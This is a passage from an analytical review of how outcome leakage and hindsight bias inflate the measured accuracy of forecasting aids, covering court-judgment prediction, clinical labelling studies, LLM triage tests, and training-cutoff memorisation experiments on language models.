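| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
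| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In the first four years, both models did much better with judgments than with the earlier documents. The neural network beat the simple model only on judgments, so a developer who chose it for its score on them would have gained almost nothing in forecasting.

When the researchers trimmed the slightly longer statements of facts in judgments to the length of the earlier documents, the simple model scored about as well as before, so length doesn't explain the gap. They conclude that the outcome of a case affects how the court words the facts. Judgments may also contain more real information, because the earlier document gives only the applicant's side, before the court has heard from the government. Both explanations are probably partly right. The neural network's score of 0.92 suggests that wording matters, because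 the network read only the first eight facts of each case. According to the researchers, these are generally about the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint tend to come later. It is hard to see how a model could score that well from such material on the legal merits alone.

The distinction makes little difference to a lawyer, who has neither the court's wording nor its findings before the judgment, so the lower score is the relevant one.

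Nobody has explained the results for 2020. The researchers checked the length of the texts, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, and found nothing unusual. Scores on the earlier documents were only slightly lower than in other years, which suggests that something changed in the judgments or in how the researchers extracted the facts, rather than in the cases. The best model's forecasts that year were right in 65% of cases, while answering "violation" every time would have been right in 67%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had trained them on equal numbers of both outcomes, so they could not learn that violations were more common.

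A newer language model did little better than always answering "violation", even with the court's own account of the facts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the statement of facts from 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases and a list of the earlier rulings the court had cited. They chose recent cases because models had memorised some well-known older ones. GPT-5.4 was right in 17 or 18 cases, depending on the prompt, and always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. The sample is too small to show much about the model's ability, but it does show that a text written after the verdict doesn't guarantee a high score. The older models had trained on many hundreds of judgments with known outcomes, so they had a better chance to learn the court's drafting habits.

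Medvedeva and McBride think the most dependable test is to forecast pending cases and wait for the rulings. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that does this for the human rights court. The site bases its forecasts on documents the court publishes early in a case, and later shows each forecast beside the decision.

### Giveaway phrases in British employment cases

Most courts don't publish anything like the human rights court's early summaries. Researchers who have only judgments can instead look for text that leaks the outcome and try to remove it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears workers' claims against employers.

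One judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid holiday. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek, to identify each claim and describe it in a few words, which gave them 33,158 claims. They paired each description with a short summary of the facts, which a language model had written for an earlier project. The task was to classify each claim by whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. They trained on 32,030 claims that DeepSeek had labelled and tested on 1,128 that a human expert had labelled from the full judgments.

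The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep outcomes out. But when two law PhD students read the summaries and claim descriptions for the test cases, at least one of them saw a leaked outcome in 289 of the 1,128 claims (26%). A summary that mentions that the tribunal struck out the claim would be an obvious example. Nearly all of the trained models did better on these 289 claims than on the rest.

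The researchers then examined their best simple model, which used 5,000 common three-word phrases. They asked DeepSeek which phrases plausibly revealed the outcome, and it picked 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They ran three experiments with these phrases and scored them by Macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three possible case outcomes.

| Phrases used in training | Phrases used in testing | Macro-F1 |
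| --- | --- | --- |
| All | All | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| All | All except the 200 giveaways | 60.9 |
| All except the 200 giveaways | All except the 200 giveaways | 61.6 |

If the test claims had the same mix of results as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "lost" would score about 22. The two PhD students, who saw the same summaries and descriptions as the models, scored about 51. A model that knew only which of the 200 phrases appeared in a case did better than these students, who had legal training. This is a poor comparison with lawyers, who would have much more than a paragraph to go on. The students also had no chance to learn from the 32,030 labelled examples.

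Watson and colleagues conclude that a good score is not evidence of legal insight, because the phrases alone are enough to produce one. They also conclude that the model hardly depends on the phrases, because its score fell by less than one point when it was trained without them. They therefore argue that researchers can use judgments for this purpose as long as they audit the text for leaks.

### How far the audit can be trusted

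The second conclusion depends on whether the list of 200 phrases contains most of the leaks. To check this, a law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek's answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%.

These figures are weaker than they look. The sample contained ten phrases that DeepSeek had classed as explicit leaks, ten as implicit leaks and ten as no leak. A reviewer who called every phrase a leak would therefore have matched DeepSeek's labels on 20 of the 30 phrases, or 67%, and tossing a coin would have matched about 50%.

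Watson and colleagues reply that the list needs to contain many strong giveaways but doesn't have to be perfect. That is reasonable for the experiment that used the 200 phrases alone, though some of those phrases may not be leaks. One of the strongest signs of a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which sounds like part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. A worker could write those words on the claim form before any hearing. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is a legitimate basis for a forecast, and the 56.1 is not entirely due to leaks.

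The leaks that DeepSeek missed are the bigger worry for the retraining experiment. If one in ten of the 4,800 phrases it cleared revealed something about the outcome, the model would still have had 480 leaks to use after the researchers removed the 200. The score would then have dropped only slightly because the model had switched to other leaks, rather than to the merits of the claims.

Even a perfect list of phrases would miss the leak in the baker's case. The statement that the baker received two warnings contains no suspicious wording, yet it reports what the judge decided to believe. The same problem arose with clinical notes, where a search for telltale terms can miss a decision that doctors have already made. An audit that searches for phrases can show that a text leaks, but finding none doesn't prove that the text is safe to use for measuring forecasts.

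### Forecasts from the filings in American lawsuits

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) avoided judgments. They collected 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 American states. After each new document in a case, they forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

They took three steps to keep later information out. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that document's date. They compared a case only with similar cases that had ended before it began. They also trained the model on the 80% of cases that started earliest and tested it on the rest.

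The model was right in 61% of its forecasts, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". When it gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a loss a probability that high, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty led to such a confident forecast of a win or a loss.

The most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won in similar earlier cases. Details about the facts, the judge and the law firms improved the forecasts for fairly clear cases but hardly helped with the most uncertain ones, where lawyers most need help.

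Some of the confident forecasts may have come after a judge had ruled on an important motion, when both sides could see the likely outcome. The model can legitimately use such a ruling because it was already on the record, but the ruling comes too late to help someone decide whether to sue. These rulings are probably not the main source of the model's confidence, because among cases with the same total number of documents, its forecasts did not on average become more certain as the case went on.

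The labels are a bigger problem because many parties settle privately, and the court's record then shows only that the plaintiff dropped the case. The researchers had to count these cases as losses. They recorded settlements in 34% of cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts estimated that about two-thirds settled. A plaintiff whose case the model confidently marks as a loss might therefore still receive a settlement.

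### Why the British and American scores are not comparable

The British model's 62.3 is a Macro-F1 score, while the American model's 61% is the share of its forecasts that were correct, so the similarity of the two figures does not show that leakage made no difference. The American model's Macro-F1 was 58.

The studies use the same measure, but their scores aren't comparable because the tasks are different. The British researchers counted a settled claim as a loss, whereas the Americans tried to treat settlement as a separate outcome. The British model had a short paragraph about each case, while the American one could draw on everything filed so far. The American researchers tested only on newer cases and made a new forecast for every document, so a long lawsuit counts many times in their results. Any of these differences could raise or lower a score by several points.

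To measure the effect of leakage, researchers need two versions of the same cases, as in the human rights study. For the Employment Tribunal, they would have to run the model on the forms that workers and employers filed before the hearing, but they can rarely get those forms.

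## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes the label

Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee and to judge the decision by its result. This can affect reviewers who label old cases for a replay, even though they usually have no motive to make the facts fit the outcome. It matters mostly for labels that record a judgement, such as "the patient needed antibiotics at 08:30", rather than a plain fact, such as whether the patient died.

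### Judging what was foreseeable

The classic experiment is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that said which outcome had supposedly occurred. Each of these four groups read a different outcome, so three read a false ending.

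| Outcome of the war | Estimate from students who read no ending | Estimate from students who read that this happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across all the events, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

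Such a rise may be justified, as Fischhoff accepts, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought. Two further experiments dealt with this objection by setting tasks with a correct answer, which is whatever people who haven't read an ending actually say. In one, students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without it, and their estimates for the reported outcome still rose by 9.2 points. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who hadn't read an ending, and the estimates rose by 8.7 points. A reviewer who has to decide whether a doctor should have suspected sepsis at 08:30 faces much the same task.

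The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who read that the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution after some defeats. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. People who write case reports and court judgments may choose their facts in a similar way.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and others found the effect in 2021 with 890 participants, at an average size of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and others in 2025 did not find it. The wider literature supports the effect more strongly. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (2016) cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, and describes the effect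 as robust across age groups, cultures and fields, including medical diagnosis. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot between tasks, so experiments with doctors are a better guide to medical labels than experiments with students.

### Rating a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probability of an outcome and asked them to rate the decision, whereas Fischhoff had measured how likely an outcome seemed. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded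 and −0.05 when the man died.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although the bet was the same.

In the medical experiment, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people and found an effect of 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. The effects in the original experiment were smaller,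 probably because each student rated both versions and many remembered their first answer. A reviewer of real records sees only one ending, so the larger estimates are more relevant to labelling.

Doctors make the same error about their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case, they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care, without revealing the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

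*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar effect among 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors. They scored the same diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Scores of 5 or below meant the trainee's performance was insufficient.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is a legitimate reason to suspect a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. A reviewer with a sparse chart might reasonably suppose that a patient who died had looked ill that morning, even if nobody wrote it down. But an aid that had only the chart could not have used the patient's appearance.

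### Radiologists who know about the tumour

After a woman develops breast cancer, screening programmes often review her earlier mammograms to see whether radiologists missed the cancer. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) examined how much this judgement depends on what the reviewers know. Six radiologists in Norway reviewed images from 231 women whose cancer had appeared between two routine screenings. In the blinded reviews, these images were mixed with others, including normal cases.

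| Type of review | Cancers labelled as missed |
| --- | --- |
| Blinded, one radiologist at a time | 20% |
| Blinded, in pairs | 23% |
| Informed about the cancer, one radiologist at a time | 36% |
| Informed about the cancer, by consensus | 34% |

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, compared informed reviews with the scores that two radiologists had given at the original screening. Among the cancers that reviewers labelled as missed, at least one of the original radiologists had been suspicious of only 21% of those found between screenings and 31% of those detected at a later screening. In most of these cases, then, two radiologists had independently seen nothing wrong. The labels still contain some information, because the figures for cancers that the reviewers did not count as missed were lower, at 8% and 10% respectively.

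Hindsight may even affect what radiologists see. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed radiologists mammograms for three seconds each and asked whether the abnormality was a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). On the noisiest images, the AUROC was 0.60 when the radiologists had already seen a clear version and 0.55 when they had not. The difference is small, but if hindsight changes what reviewers see, they can't correct for it just by trying to be fair.

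The evidence from chest images is more mixed. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (2016) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read the same 40 images twice, two weeks apart. Littlefair reports in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* that they located more of the nodules on the second reading, when they knew more about the outcome. They also raised more false alarms in the part of the lung where the nodule was supposed to be, and were no better at telling which patients had a nodule. Since the informed reading always came second, practice may explain some of the gain.

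### What hindsight does to an aid's score

Tests of AI already use these labels. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (2024) includes 729 cancer cases in which two experienced radiologists compared the images with earlier ones that the screening programme had reported as normal. They labelled a cancer "missed" if they could see it on the earlier image and nobody had acted on it. The reviewers had the pathology report, so these women certainly had cancer, and an aid that marks the right spot on the earlier image has found a real cancer. But the label also implies that a competent radiologist would have found it, which is less certain.

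Hindsight distorts a test more when the label is a judgement about what someone should have done. Suppose 100 patients look exactly alike at 08:30, and 20 of them later develop sepsis. Reviewers who know the outcomes say that 15 of those 20 needed antibiotics at 08:30, but only 5 of the other 80 did. An aid that uses only the information from 08:30 has to give all 100 patients the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. An aid whose inputs include the discharge codes, which show who developed sepsis, can reach an AUROC of 0.84. Labels made with hindsight therefore raise the score of an aid whose inputs leak the outcome. Researchers who fix only the leakage will see the aid's score fall and may wrongly conclude that they have made it worse.

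Reviewers can also use a better test to decide what a poorer one should have shown. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, tested two commercial aids on X-rays from patients who also had a CT scan, usually within days. The CT scans showed 3,573 abnormalities, and radiologists judged 1,981 of them (55%) to be visible on the X-ray. The researchers measured how many of those 1,981 each aid detected, which is sensible because an aid can't find what the image doesn't show. But the radiologists had looked at the CT scan first, so they may have counted some abnormalities as visible that nobody would have noticed on the X-ray alone.

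The score can depend heavily on which abnormalities are counted. An aid that found all 1,981 visible abnormalities and no others would have a detection rate of 100% if only visible ones counted, but 55% if every abnormality on the CT scans counted. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues note that the two ways of counting also gave different results in earlier research.

### A sepsis label that comes too late

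A formal definition doesn't require a reviewer's opinion, but it may mark the wrong moment. Many sepsis aids learn to predict when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics in vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

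A replay will count an aid's warning as early if it comes four hours before the formal onset of sepsis, but the average clinician in the survey would have started antibiotics three hours before that warning. The survey's results are consistent with the hospital records from Michigan, where doctors had usually ordered a test or treatment for sepsis before the patient met the criteria.

Training aids on the time when clinicians would treat is the obvious remedy, but an aid that copied their caution might prompt a lot of unnecessary treatment. The survey can't show how often these clinicians would give antibiotics to people who turned out not to need them, because all eight cases were patients with sepsis. Eight cases are also too few to give a reliable average for sepsis in general, however many clinicians read them.

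### Labels that copy the past decision

Researchers can avoid hindsight by using the original decision as the correct answer, since whoever made it did not know the outcome. But they then penalize an aid whenever it disagrees with the decision-maker, even if the aid is right.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models placed each patient on a five-level urgency scale, and the correct answer was the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had chosen at the time. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with the physicians most often, in 59% of cases, and Grok 4.0 least often, in 34%. The researchers also measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It counts a two-level gap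 four times as heavily as a one-level gap. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.18.

On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had. Nedos and colleagues call this over-triage. It may well be, but they did not follow the patients up, so they could not check whether some deteriorated in the waiting room. They also describe the slower, reasoning version of GPT-5 as having a "dangerous" tendency to send patients home, but the evidence is only that physicians had admitted those patients, not that they needed to be admitted.

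If physicians choose the right level for 80% of patients, a perfect model would agree with them 80% of the time, while a model that copied all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time. Physician error probably isn't the main reason for the low scores in Thessaloniki, though. For DeepSeek to have been right every time, the physicians would have had to be wrong about 41% of their patients. The physicians had annual training in the scale and could see the patient, while the models had only a short text. The study is therefore decent evidence that these 2025 models were not ready to replace triage physicians, but the same method would be a poor test of a model that was about as good as the physicians or better.

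### Language models as reviewers

Reading old charts is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to label or grade cases, as the British employment study did with DeepSeek. A model needs the outcome to report whether a claimant won, but if it is given the outcome when judging whether a decision was reasonable, it might show the same bias as Caplan's anaesthesiologists.

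Researchers have started to test for related problems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for hindsight bias by measuring whether a model's estimates move towards the true value once the model has seen it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for "fallacy oversight", in which a model that grades answers ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final result. This resembles outcome bias but isn't quite the same, because a correct answer to a maths problem is some evidence of good reasoning, while a win at roulette is no evidence of a good bet.

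*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which irrelevant details, namely fake references and rich formatting, influenced both language-model and human graders. None of this measures how much a model's opinion of a doctor's decision depends on what happened to the patient. Anyone who plans to use a model as a reviewer can measure that with Caplan's method, by giving the model the same chart with two different endings. The test is easier to run on a model than on a doctor, because a new session with the model contains no record of how it rated the first version.

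### Keeping the outcome out of the label

Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome is the easiest remedy, but it hardly works. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average effect of knowing the outcome only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

Hiding the outcome works better. In Norway, it reduced the share of cancers that individual radiologists labelled as missed from 36% to 20%. Even 20% may overstate the share in ordinary screening, because nearly half of the study's cases were cancers, which gave the radiologists more reason than usual to be suspicious. Informed reviews are still useful for teaching, since they show what an early cancer can look like. The Norwegian study recommends using both kinds of review, as Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) did in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*.

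Later orders and transfers in a hospital chart also reveal the outcome, so reviewers need the record as it stood at the decision time. But they then lose information that would help them diagnose the patient. Researchers can solve this by using two groups of reviewers. One group reads the whole record and decides whether the patient had an infection. The other reads only what was available at 08:30 and decides whether a doctor should have given antibiotics. The second group should not see the original doctor's decision either, or they may simply endorse it.

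Using several reviewers reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but it can't remove a bias they all share. Informed radiologists in Norway labelled almost as many cancers "missed" when working by consensus as when working alone. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists who reviewed 48 reports agreed more often than chance would predict about whether the care was appropriate. Such agreement is reassuring only if the reviewers didn't know the outcome, because otherwise the outcome may explain why they agreed. Asking a single language model repeatedly is an even weaker safeguard. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for several estimates does not reliably remove bias.

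Some reviewers score the reasoning and the result separately, but outcome bias can still affect the reasoning score. Baron and Hershey explicitly asked for ratings of the quality of thinking, and the results still affected those ratings. The Dutch supervisors commented mostly on the trainees' diagnostic process, yet their scores depended on how the patient fared. Separate scores are therefore likely to help only if whoever scores the reasoning doesn't know the result. Researchers can hide the result from a language model by deleting the ending before giving it the case, although the model may have learned the ending of a well-known case from its training data. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a form of blinding reduces other biases in such models.

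## Tests of whether language models remember the outcomes

A language model can learn how a case ended even if the case is not famous. Suppose researchers ask a model to forecast an appeal ruling from June 2024 and give it only documents from before April. If the model's training text runs to the end of 2025, it may include news reports of the ruling, a law firm's newsletter about it and later judgments that cite it. The model could then answer from memory, even if its training data included neither the researchers' question nor the court file. Watson and colleagues warn that commentary and later judgments make this a particular danger in law.

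Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace the problem to events after the decision time, which determine both the outcome and what people write afterwards. Any training text from between the decision time and the training cutoff (the date when the developer says the training data ends) can therefore carry information about the outcome, even if it doesn't state the result. For example, an article about layoffs at the losing company might shift the forecast.

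Tests that look for memorised wording can miss a model's memory of the outcome. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the exact second sentence. The researchers checked the closest tenth of the answers and found no exact matches. But a model that can't reproduce the sentence could still remember the patient's diagnosis, such as brucellosis. *EarlyDx* (2026) asked models to continue radiology reports from the MIMIC database. The results could not rule out that the proprietary models had seen the reports, and the researchers point out that no test of this kind can rule out exposure that affects a model's answers without making it repeat the text.

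### Scores before and after the cutoff

To check whether a model remembers outcomes, researchers usually compare its accuracy on cases from before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later ones. If the model does much better on the older cases, they suspect that it remembers them.

Brodeur and colleagues compared the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview on published diagnostic puzzles from before and after its training cutoff. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the older puzzles and 73.5% of the newer ones, which was not a significant difference. These percentages imply 109 older puzzles and 34 newer ones. With so few puzzles, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 10 points higher on the newer ones to 23 points higher on the older ones, so a lot of memorisation could have gone unnoticed. An earlier study of ChatGPT, *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's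 test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, had only 9 newer case reports to compare with 54 older ones, so a single case would have changed the accuracy on the newer reports by 11 points.

The main problem, which larger samples would not fix, is that a model's training text legitimately contains more information about times near its cutoff. If the text ends in December, it includes recent polls for an election in January but may not even name the candidates for one the following October. The model will probably forecast the January election better, although neither result was in its training text.

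Zhang and Stadie showed that this effect alone can make a model fail the check. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions that includes the crowd's forecasts from prediction platforms at the time. For each model, they kept only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, so it could not have memorised the answers. They measured how far each model's Brier score beat the crowd's, and compared that margin between the earlier and later halves of the questions.

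GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that all four remembered the answers, which did not exist when their training data ended. MiniMax-M3 did not do significantly better on the earlier half, but it had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest period of usable questions. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on that shorter period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant.

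They also take this second result as evidence that the stated cutoffs are correct, which is less convincing. If GPT-5's training data had run six months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, its gap would still have disappeared in a test that began in March 2026. The experiment therefore relies on the developers' dates, though the argument about January and October elections does not.

Equal scores can also mislead. Without leakage, a model might have a Brier score of 0.25 on older cases and 0.20 on newer ones because the newer ones are easier. If remembering outcomes improves the older score to 0.20, the two scores match and the check misses the leakage. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, found similar performance on newer medical puzzles and took this as reducing concerns about leakage. *Multi-Legal-Bench*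 (2026), which found no sign that models did better on court decisions they could have seen, says more cautiously that its comparison "bounds memorisation rather than excluding it". Even a bound requires some assumption about how hard the two groups of cases are.

### What scores alone can establish

Zhang and Stadie prove that this is a general problem. Let $g$ be the time between the training cutoff and the date of the outcome, negative if the outcome came first, and let $x$ describe how hard the case is. The researchers observe the model's average Brier loss, $m(x,g)$. They want to know $m_0(x,g)$, the loss the same model would have if it used only legitimate information. The difference is the leakage, $L$:

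$$m(x,g)=m_0(x,g)-L(x,g),\qquad L\ge 0,\qquad L=0 \text{ for } g\ge 0.$$

The last condition holds because a model cannot remember something that happened after its training data ended. The inflation $B$ is the average of $L$ over cases from before the cutoff. The theorem says that forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with any value in the range

$$0\;\le\; B\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\,1-m\mid G<0\,],$$

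where $G$ is the value of $g$ for a randomly chosen case.

For cases before the cutoff, the honest loss could have been $m_0=m+t(1-m)$ for any $t$ from 0 to 1, because this value is always between $m$ and 1. The inflation would then be $t$ times the upper limit. Every choice of $t$ produces the same forecasts and outcomes, so we cannot tell from the data which one is right. As with the unknown outcomes of jailed defendants, more cases do not narrow the range.

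If a model's average loss on old cases is 0.15, the inflation is between 0 and 0.85. The upper end is absurd, because the model would have to be certain and wrong every time without leakage. Answering 0.5 to every question gives a loss of 0.25. If we assume that the model would do at least that well without leakage, the upper limit falls to 0.10. The model's whole advantage over answering 0.5 every time could still have come from memory.

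### The value of a partial memory

A model may have only a vague memory of an outcome. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a pull towards the truth. If $P_0$ is the honest forecast, $Y$ is the outcome and $w$ is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1, the model's forecast is

$$P=(1-w)P_0+wY.$$

Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives $P-Y=(1-w)(P_0-Y)$, so the pull shrinks the error by a factor of $1-w$. The honest Brier loss is $b=(P_0-Y)^2$, and the loss with leakage is $(1-w)^2b$. The inflation for that question is the difference between them:

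$$b-(1-w)^2b=b(2w-w^2).$$

For example, take an honest forecast of 0.2 for an event that happened.

| Pull towards the truth ($w$) | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If a model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to that outcome, the forecast gets three quarters of the possible improvement in Brier score, because the score squares the error.

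The gain also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the honest loss would have been only 0.01, and a pull of 0.5 would have reduced it by 0.0075 instead of 0.48. An audit that only counts how many cases the model has seen would treat these two cases alike. Leakage therefore exaggerates a model's skill most on surprising cases, where a doctor or lawyer would also most value a second opinion.

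The rule assumes that leaked information always improves the forecast, but an early news report that named the wrong winner would make it worse. Zhang and Stadie's methods for measuring leakage don't need this assumption, but they measure only the net effect of helpful and misleading information.

### Two designs that can measure leakage

Researchers need some outside information about how the model would have done without leakage. One source is the cutoff itself. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as time passes, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden jump in the loss at that point is therefore a sign of leakage:

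$$L(x,0^-)=m(x,0^+)-m(x,0^-),$$

where $0^-$ means just before the cutoff and $0^+$ just after it.

If the loss is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after it, the estimated leakage near the cutoff is 0.04. This estimate does not directly measure leakage for cases from years earlier. It may also be too low, because people take time to write about an event and developers take time to collect that writing, so the training data may contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff.

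The method also requires an accurate cutoff date. *FinCutBench* (2026) discusses ways to estimate when a model's knowledge really ends, such as looking for a change in its scores on dated questions.

The other design uses a second model whose cutoff comes before all the test cases. If the first model's loss rises from 0.14 on older cases to 0.20 on newer ones, while the second model's rises from 0.17 to 0.19 on the same cases, the estimated inflation is $0.06-0.02=0.04$, which makes the first model's corrected loss on the older cases 0.18. The older and newer groups must contain a similar mix of cases, or the calculation must adjust for the differences.

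The second model can be worse overall, but its legitimate knowledge has to decline in the same way as the first model's. Such a model is hard to find. One with a very old cutoff has almost no information about either group of cases, so its loss hardly changes between them, and the calculation then counts all of the first model's more recent knowledge as leakage.

### Planting outcomes in twin models

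To check whether these designs work, Zhang and Stadie deliberately created leakage. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 95 million tokens (word pieces) of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same for both models, except that one model's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. Both models were therefore trained on recent events, but only one was trained on the answers. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question to have 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents in the training data.

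The twin that had read the outcomes gained nothing on questions with no documents. On questions with documents, its Brier loss was lower than the other twin's by about 0.01 after one copy, 0.04 after 16 copies and 0.063 after 64. The other twin had seen no outcomes, but it still beat the original model by 0.036 on these topics, so legitimate background knowledge helped almost as much as 16 copies of the answer.

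This was brief extra training on one model, but there is similar evidence from models trained from scratch. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed published results from Hubble, a set of models with exam-style questions and answers planted in their training text. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

The twins only partly supported the rule for individual questions. At 64 copies, the inflation rose from 0.010 on the fifth of questions that the twin without the outcomes had forecast best to 0.128 on the fifth it had forecast worst. The rule predicted a steeper rise because it assumed the same pull on every question, but the documents moved the model less on the questions with the largest errors. When Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the inflation was about the same in all three groups (0.068,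 0.068 and 0.053). The rule explains fairly well where leakage helped once the outcomes are known, but it does not reliably identify the affected questions in advance.

They then tested whether an auditor who knew nothing about the planted documents could have found the leakage. At the date where the planted outcomes stopped, the loss jumped by 0.052 in the twin given those outcomes and by 0.012 in the other. The jump design detected the leakage but overstated it. The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, so an auditor who subtracted the whole jump from the model's score would have overcorrected. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were "no", which made the twin given them lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm on the older questions but made its forecasts worse on the newer ones, where "yes" was more common.

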